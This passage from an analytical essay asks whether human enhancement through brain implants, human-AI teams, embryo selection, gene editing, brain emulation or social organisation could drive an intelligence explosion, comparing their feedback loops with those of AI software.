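The formula assumes that people keep working the same way, which they might not. Someone who can search the internet in seconds looks up things that would never have been worth a trip to a library. If asking an AI system a question took no more effort than remembering a name, a researcher might do it hundreds of times a day, and the benefit could be much greater than the time saved on each question. The size of the benefit would then depend on how good the answers were, and therefore on how good the AI was.

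The same arithmetic limits how much machines can speed up work they share with people. If AI did 95 per cent of a research project instantly and people did the remaining 5 per cent at their present speed, the whole project could go at most 20 times as fast, so a year's progress would take about 18 days. Progress could be faster still only if people did less of the work or did it faster.

There are cases in which communication really would be the bottleneck. Loosmore (2026), in *Leverage Laws*, considers a person who hands tasks to an AI agent. The paper defines leverage as the hours of human work the agent saves, divided by the hours the person spends explaining the task, answering questions and checking the result. As AI improves and remembers more about the user's earlier projects, the questions and checking could shrink towards nothing. But the person would still have to explain whatever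 was new about the task, which sets a ceiling:

Maximum leverage = work saved × rate of explanation / amount of new information

Suppose an agent saves a person 40 hours of work on a task, but the person must first give it 36,000 bits of new information. At 20 bits per second, Loosmore's approximate limit for speech, explaining the task takes half an hour, so the leverage (hours saved per hour of explaining) is 80. An implant that let the person explain twice as fast would raise it to 160.

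This is probably the most favourable case for a faster link, but Loosmore does not test the theoretical formula on real projects. The formula also assumes that the person already knows what to ask for. People often work this out as they explain it, especially in research, and a faster link wouldn't help them decide. They can also increase their leverage without an implant, since one explanation may be enough for a task that the agent repeats a thousand times.

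### Could a person and an AI do it together?

An implant would connect a person to a computer, perhaps one running a very capable AI system. Supporters could argue that the person and the computer should count as one mind, which might start an intelligence explosion even if neither could do so alone.

It is hard to say what the person and the AI each contribute. If the AI does the research, AI has reached the capability threshold and the person adds little. If the person does the research, the loop can go no faster than a person can think. Participants in *SRG 4* had a similar disagreement about teams. One claimed that there was no upper limit to the intelligence of people working with ever better AI, and another replied that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI. The first agreed, but argued that AI would have serious weaknesses in some areas and would need people to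 make up for them.

That answer is reasonable, because research might need both people and AI. Suppose an AI system could run any experiment but couldn't tell which ones were worth doing, while a person could choose well but was far too slow to run them all. Together they could run a research programme quickly, though neither could alone. AI companies already work in roughly this way, and in Tadepalli's model such a partnership can produce an intelligence explosion even if some tasks are never automated.

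However, the partnership doesn't need an implant. OpenAI's researchers direct their agents through keyboards and screens. In Tadepalli's model, the explosion depends on AI taking over more of people's tasks, not on faster communication. A faster link would matter if people and AI spent much of their time waiting for each other to communicate, or if it let people contribute something they couldn't put into words.

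Such a contribution is possible. Jiang lists error signals and competing plans among the things a high-capacity implant might detect. An experienced researcher may sense that something is wrong with an experiment before she can explain why. If an AI system could recognise this reaction in her brain, it might learn the kind of judgement that many researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues expected to be hard for AI. But once the system had learned this judgement well enough, it could work without her, and the implant would have helped create an AI that could start an intelligence explosion by itself.

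### How well human-AI teams perform

Experiments give limited support to the idea that a person and an AI do better together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, the teams did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to help when the person was better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. The teams also did better at creating content than at making decisions.

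Those experiments used ordinary computers and appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, so the AI involved was much weaker than today's. A person linked directly to an AI might cooperate with it more smoothly. But people in such teams often don't know when to trust the AI over their own judgement, and receiving its advice faster wouldn't solve that problem.

Chess has already gone through the change these results would predict. In the 2000s, a competent player with a laptop could beat both the best human players and much more powerful computers. Programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little.

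AI research may be going through a similar change. OpenAI's agents still often need human help with longer tasks, but in Anthropic's tests Claude Mythos Preview usually chose the next research step better than the company's researchers did. A researcher with the final say would improve on such a system only if she could tell when she was right. These are company reports, not controlled comparisons between human-AI teams and AI working alone, but they suggest that a human partner's value depends mainly on her judgement. To stay useful as the AI improved, she would need an implant that improved her judgement, not just one with a fast connection.

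## Could enhanced people start the explosion themselves?

Suppose an implant improved researchers' judgement and made them markedly more intelligent. They could design a better implant, use it to become more intelligent still, and design another. Whether this led to an explosion would depend on how much each implant helped in designing the next and how long each round took.

### One round of human enhancement

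In each round, the enhanced researchers would design a device, wait for tests in animals and then in people, have it implanted, and learn to use it.

More intelligent designers could design a device sooner, but its long-term effects would take just as long to appear in a trial. For example, scar tissue may gradually weaken the signal. The trial would also have to show that the device made people better researchers, which could take years because research projects often last that long.

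Suppose a round takes five years, with one year for design, three for testing, and one for surgery and learning. Even if the designers became intelligent enough to do their part instantly, a round would still take four years. Five years may be too optimistic. Neuralink's device isn't meant to make anyone more intelligent yet, and it is still in trials after more than two years.

AI software has an advantage at almost every stage.

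| | People with implants | AI software |
|---|---|---|
| Generation time | Probably years | Seconds for a change of prompt, months for a newly trained model |
| Copying | Each user needs an operation and has to learn separately | Each copy has everything the original learned |
| Running in parallel | Limited by the number of trained people | Limited by computing power |
| Modification | Mistakes can injure the user, and surgery is hard to undo | Developers can test a change on one copy and go back to the old version |

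In *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), the philosopher David Pearce, a leading supporter of biological enhancement, argues that people will reach superintelligence by rewriting their own genes. But he accepts that genetic change has always been slow, whereas programmers can copy software without limit and edit, test and debug it easily.

The ability to be copied gives AI a particularly large advantage over enhanced people. A factory could produce thousands of identical implants, but it couldn't give one user the skills of another. If one implant researcher in ten had the new device, and it made each of them 10 per cent more productive, the field would gain only 1 per cent. By contrast, a company that built a better AI to do its research could replace every copy of the old one as soon as it finished testing.

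Copies can also specialise. One participant in *SRG 4* pointed out that even a person far more intelligent than John von Neumann would not have the time or memory to become an expert in every field. An AI developer could train a separate copy for each field.

### An illustration

The next table shows how much the length of a round could matter. It is an illustration, not a forecast, and assumes that every round makes research 10 per cent more productive.

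| Length of each round | Rounds in 20 years | Research productivity after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4 | 1.5 times the starting level |
| 1 year | 20 | 6.7 times |
| 3 months | 80 | About 2,000 times |

Nobody has measured the gain per round for either implants or AI software, so the 10 per cent is arbitrary. The calculation also ignores diminishing returns, which could remove nearly all the advantage of short rounds. If the gain started at 10 per cent and halved each round, four rounds would raise productivity by 20 per cent and eighty rounds by 21 per cent.

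An implant might bring a larger gain per round than a software update. To match the three-month loop's total gain after 20 years, each new device would have to make researchers almost seven times as productive. A smaller gain could still produce an explosion. If each device doubled productivity, four rounds would multiply it by 16, which would fit a year's progress into about 23 days. So slow rounds don't rule out an explosion, but each device would have to be an enormous improvement on the last.

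If each round brings the same proportional gain and takes the same amount of time, growth is only exponential. Ord's theorem rules out infinite growth in a finite time as long as the rounds have a minimum length.

### Could people shorten the rounds?

The most promising way to speed up the human loop is to update the software in implants people already have. If a thousand researchers had implants, a company could send them all a better decoder overnight. Updates every three months would make the rounds as short as those in the AI example. Neuralink's transfer of a decoder between participants suggests that users could also benefit from one another's data.

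However, the gains would probably run out sooner. A better decoder can only use the signals the electrodes pick up, and users might need time to adjust to each change. Developers could get past this limit by connecting the implant to an AI system outside the head and improving that system. But then most of the improvement would be in the AI, which might not need the person.

Developers could also start designing the next device before the current one finished its trials. New devices would come out more often, but the feedback wouldn't be any quicker, because the designers wouldn't yet have the extra ability the device in trials was meant to give them.

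Enhanced researchers might also find better ways of testing. An accurate computer model of the brain might replace some animal testing and predict which designs would fail. But building one would require much more detailed knowledge of the brain than scientists have now, and regulators would still want to see the device work in people.

One clear advantage of implants over genetic enhancement is that they could help adults who are already researchers. In a comment on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, an essay about the dangers of human intelligence amplification (HIA), a supporter of genetic enhancement says implants could in theory work much sooner.

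### Selecting embryos

In fertility treatment, doctors usually fertilise several eggs and choose which embryo to implant. They can already test embryos for single-gene diseases. In principle, parents could also choose the embryo whose genes predict the highest intelligence.

The best-known estimates come from Shulman and Bostrom's *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about the paper, they calculated that choosing the best of ten embryos would raise IQ by an average of 11.5 points over choosing one at random. They assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 points in the embryos' genetic prospects. The best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and 1.54 × 7.5 is about 11.5. Each additional embryo adds less, so the best of a hundred would be about 19 points above the mean.

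These figures assume a perfect ranking of the embryos, and real predictions are much worse. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* calculates that the best possible genetic score of the usual kind would give about 6 IQ points with ten embryos. A person's IQ score differs by more than that, 8 points on average, when they retake the test a month later. The limit is low because siblings share much of their DNA and genetic scores for intelligence predict differences within families poorly. By the same method, the genetic scores available when the paper appeared would give about 3.5 points.

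Few patients have ten healthy embryos to choose from, and the best one may not survive storage or lead to a birth. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis based on the technology of 2016 and 2017, accounted for these limits and found a gain of less than one IQ point for typical patients. That gain is far too small to start an explosion, though better genetic scores would increase it.

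The delay is an even greater problem. A commenter on *New cause area*, a proposal to fund human intelligence amplification, notes that an enhanced child born today would not be an active researcher for 20 to 25 years. In the illustration above, the first round would still be unfinished after 20 years. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that embryo selection alone would probably have significant but not drastic effects over the next 50 years, though large effects could build up over several generations.

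They also described a way to fit many generations of selection into a few years. In *iterated embryo selection*, which Shulman first proposed in 2009, laboratory staff would:

1. Test a number of embryos and select the best.
2. Take stem cells from them and turn these into sperm and eggs, which might take six months or less.
3. Combine the sperm and eggs to make new embryos.
4. Repeat the process until the genetic changes had added up to a large effect.

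A dozen rounds would take about six years at this pace, and *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimates that they could raise a trait by many standard deviations. One standard deviation of IQ is 15 points, so even a gain of four standard deviations would raise an average score of 100 to 160. Nobody knows how far such predictions hold outside the normal human range, since the genetic scores are based on data from ordinary people.

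The main technical obstacle is making human sperm and eggs from stem cells. *Iterated embryo selection*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a median forecast of 2033 for the first birth using this technique. A reliable process that works for many rounds would probably take longer. In surveys, only 13 to 28 per cent of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence, although approval of IVF rose sharply after the first IVF birth in 1978.

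Iterated embryo selection can repeat quickly, but it lacks the feedback that an intelligence explosion requires. Embryos can't do research, so earlier rounds of selection don't make later ones easier. The gains can contribute to further improvement only once the children grow up, so a full cycle takes about 30 years. Selection can also only recombine genetic variants that the original donors carried. To go further, researchers would have to add new variants by editing genes.

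### Pearce's "biointelligence explosion"

Pearce agrees that changing embryos would be too slow to count as an explosion. He thinks that enhancing people one generation at a time would take hundreds or even thousands of years to reach superintelligence. He puts his hopes in adults who edit their own genes, whom he calls "biohackers". They would change a few genes at first and eventually hundreds, getting better at planning the next changes as they went. They might also grow new brain cells and enlarge their skulls to make room for them.

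Pearce's proposal is closer than embryo selection to the process Good described, because the same person could go through many rounds of gene editing. Computers would make each round faster. A biohacker would enter her genetic data, simulate a change, adjust it and simulate it again before trying it on herself. Pearce expects user-friendly editing tools to let most people take part without understanding the underlying code.

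One of his own examples shows how difficult this could be. Mice with extra copies of a gene called NR2B learn better but seem to feel more pain. Someone who made the same edit might add a second to reduce the pain, but that edit could have side effects too. Each new edit can interact with all the earlier ones, so there are 45 pairs that could interact with 10 edits and 4,950 with 100.

Simulation could find some of the harmful combinations, but it would have to predict how a change in genes affects a whole brain, which nobody can do now. Pearce says that proper long-term trials in people would take decades and might be impossible to control well. Everyone except identical twins has different genes, and even identical twins differ in which genes are active. An AI developer can run two identical copies of a system, change one of them and compare the results within hours.

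Pearce expects biohackers to ignore regulators and experiment on themselves. They wouldn't have to wait for approval, but they would still have to wait to learn whether a change was safe. The harm from an edit might take years to show, and by then the biohacker could have made several more edits. Accidents among the most ambitious people would also remove the researchers the loop depended on.

His route also relies on AI. "Narrow" AI, which is good at a limited range of tasks, would help people edit their genes, and he says smarter AI would create more opportunities for improvement. When he wrote, it was reasonable to expect such tools to remain narrow for a long time. AI systems now write most of the code at some AI companies, so a system that could predict the effects of hundreds of gene edits might also be able to do much of AI research.

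Pearce also prefers biology because he thinks that digital computers are not conscious and that consciousness is essential to what he calls "full-spectrum" superintelligence. If he is right, machines may never have some of an enhanced person's abilities. But an explosion could begin with the ability to improve AI software, and progress on that task so far has not required settling whether the systems are conscious.

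### Copying a whole brain

Whole brain emulation starts with a human brain but produces software. In one possible procedure, which Bostrom described in The Conversation, technicians would preserve a brain, cut it into thin slices and photograph them through microscopes. Software would trace the connections between nerve cells. Researchers would then combine this map with models of how each type of cell behaves and run the result on a powerful computer. Bostrom thought this would take very advanced technology but no new theoretical breakthrough.

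If emulation worked, an emulated person could avoid most of the delays in the human loop. An emulated student who thought ten times as fast as a person could finish a five-year doctorate in six months, apart from any waiting for experiments. The company running her could then make a thousand copies with the same education. Researchers could also add simulated nerve cells to one copy and see whether it became more intelligent, though a mistake might harm a conscious being.

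Emulated human minds could therefore start an explosion without any breakthrough in machine learning. But that explosion would rely on fast hardware and on copying and editing minds, as an AI explosion would. Emulation is much closer to AI than to an implant in this respect, so its potential to start an explosion is not evidence that people with implants could start one.

It is also doubtful that emulation would arrive first. Bostrom expected that before researchers could copy a particular person's brain, they would learn enough about the brain to help programmers build "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows some of its methods. *Biological superintelligence*, a forum post, proposes using limited AI to speed up work on emulation, implants and engineered brains so that they arrive before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. One commenter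 replied that most people expect AGI to come before either emulation or interfaces good enough to extend the brain, but gave no citations.

### A social explosion

The routes discussed so far aim to produce more intelligent individuals. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that this focus is mistaken because intelligence comes mainly from interaction. They expect the next explosion to involve a society of people and AI agents instead of a single mind that improves itself.

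They support this with history. Among primates, intelligence increased with the size of social groups. Language later allowed each generation to build on what the last one knew, and writing, law and bureaucracy let large numbers of people coordinate over long periods. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not have to understand the economy he helped to run. None of these institutions required a better brain for each new advance.

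This is probably the best precedent for an explosion without AI or implants. Kremer's population figures suggest that growth in human knowledge sped up further growth for a long time. But this took many thousands of years, and people still had to be born, grow up and learn. Better institutions can spread faster than better brains, since a company can reorganise its staff without surgery. Even so, reorganisation alone seems unlikely to make research ten times as fast, then ten times as fast again.

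AI agents can reorganise much more quickly. Evans and colleagues describe agents that split into copies, give each copy part of a problem and then combine the results. A copy that gets stuck could create a group of helpers that disappears once it has solved the problem. Something similar seems to happen within a single model. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 solved hard problems partly by simulating a debate between different points of view. Strengthening this behaviour made the models more accurate.

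Better organisation of this kind could raise Trammell's limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Evans and colleagues suggest borrowing from a century of research on human teams, including how they divide work and handle disagreement. They expect billions of people to interact with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of agents.

They use the term loosely when they claim that the explosion is "already here." They don't measure how fast collective intelligence is growing or whether each gain makes the next one easier, and a society can become more capable every year without its progress speeding up. Their account also depends on AI, since most of the minds they describe are not biological. People would belong to this society without needing implants.

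### Enhanced people might build advanced AI sooner

A single generation of enhanced people could start an explosion if they became intelligent enough to build AI that could improve itself. The AI could then go through the later rounds of improvement instead of people. This indirect route avoids the slowest part of repeated human enhancement, so it is the most plausible way for enhancement to cause an explosion.

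Bostrom expected enhancement to hasten advanced AI in this way. He did not think it would let people keep up with machines, because the limits of computer hardware are far above those of any brain. He still thought enhancement was desirable on balance, since more competent people would be in charge of the transition.

*HIA and X-risk part 2* argues that enhancement would speed up work most where progress depends on very difficult ideas. Theoretical AI research is a good example, and it also appeals to people who like technical puzzles. It is hard to regulate because people can do it on ordinary computers. Large training runs depend less on new ideas, but the money and status they offer could attract many of the enhanced people.

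Governments might not speed up as much. Officials would still have to learn about the dangers, negotiate with one another and deal with other business, and most of them would have grown up without enhancement. If research accelerated and regulation did not, regulators could lose control of the research. AI companies might even hurry before enhancement arrived, for fear that more intelligent competitors would overtake them. The essay offers these as possibilities, and its author doesn't believe all of them.

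Safety research might also fall behind if there were many enhanced researchers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) said in *New Paper* (2013), a post about Shulman and Bostrom's work, that AI research is easier to divide among many people than research on making AI safe. But MIRI also thought that a more intelligent humanity might be wiser, and could not tell which effect would be larger.

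For the genetic route, the argument may matter little in practice. A child born in 2027 would start research around 2050, while OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Even if it were 15 years late, OpenAI's system would arrive first. *FAQ*, by a supporter of genetic enhancement, acknowledges that this objection is very common. According to the commenter on *New cause area*, its author replies that AGI might be 40 or 50 years away, in which case bringing enhancement forward by ten years would still be worthwhile. An implant for adults could arrive before an enhanced generation, but researchers would first have to find a way to make healthy people more intelligent.

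### Or they might choose to wait

Enhanced people might choose not to build advanced AI even if they could. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), by the same author as the second part, argues that more intelligent people would be more likely to recognise the danger and refuse. The author assumes that AGI would kill everyone unless researchers had first solved the very hard problem of aligning it with human interests. On that assumption, most leaders of AI research would stop if they understood the danger, because they don't want to die.

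Understanding can make a remote danger feel immediate. Someone who knows how viruses spread fears a needle just used on an infected person, even though the virus is invisible. The author similarly thinks that people who could see more clearly how an AI might improve itself would find it harder to dismiss the risk. AI researchers can now tell themselves that their critics don't understand the technology. That would be difficult if many plainly more capable people, who understood AI better than the researchers did, said that nobody should build it.

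Enhanced people could also weaken the motive for building AGI. Supporters of AGI hope it will cure diseases, slow ageing and make everyone richer. If millions of exceptionally intelligent people were already making rapid progress on these problems, there would be less reason to risk building it.

These arguments depend on the author's view of how dangerous advanced AI is. Someone who thought it was likely to be safe could expect enhanced people to agree and build it sooner. Intelligent people also do not always act on what they know. The author admits that they can deceive themselves when their careers depend on it, and notes in the second part that large-scale AI research has grown quickly despite many public warnings. Some of the people doing that research are already exceptionally intelligent.

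Restraint also requires much wider agreement than building does. Suppose enhancement produced 10,000 people capable of creating self-improving AI, and 99 per cent refused to work on it. The other 100 might be enough for one company. The majority would have to stop them, perhaps through laws or control of computer chips, which would depend on governments as well as intelligence. The author hopes that wide access to enhancement would also strengthen the majority by making everyone better at enforcing rules.

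Deliberately delaying AGI would give enhancement more time to work. According to *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Yudkowsky sees enhancement as a main way to avoid disaster, because much more intelligent people might solve the alignment problem. But his plan assumes that people have already delayed AGI for a while. If enhancement takes decades, unenhanced people would have to arrange that delay.
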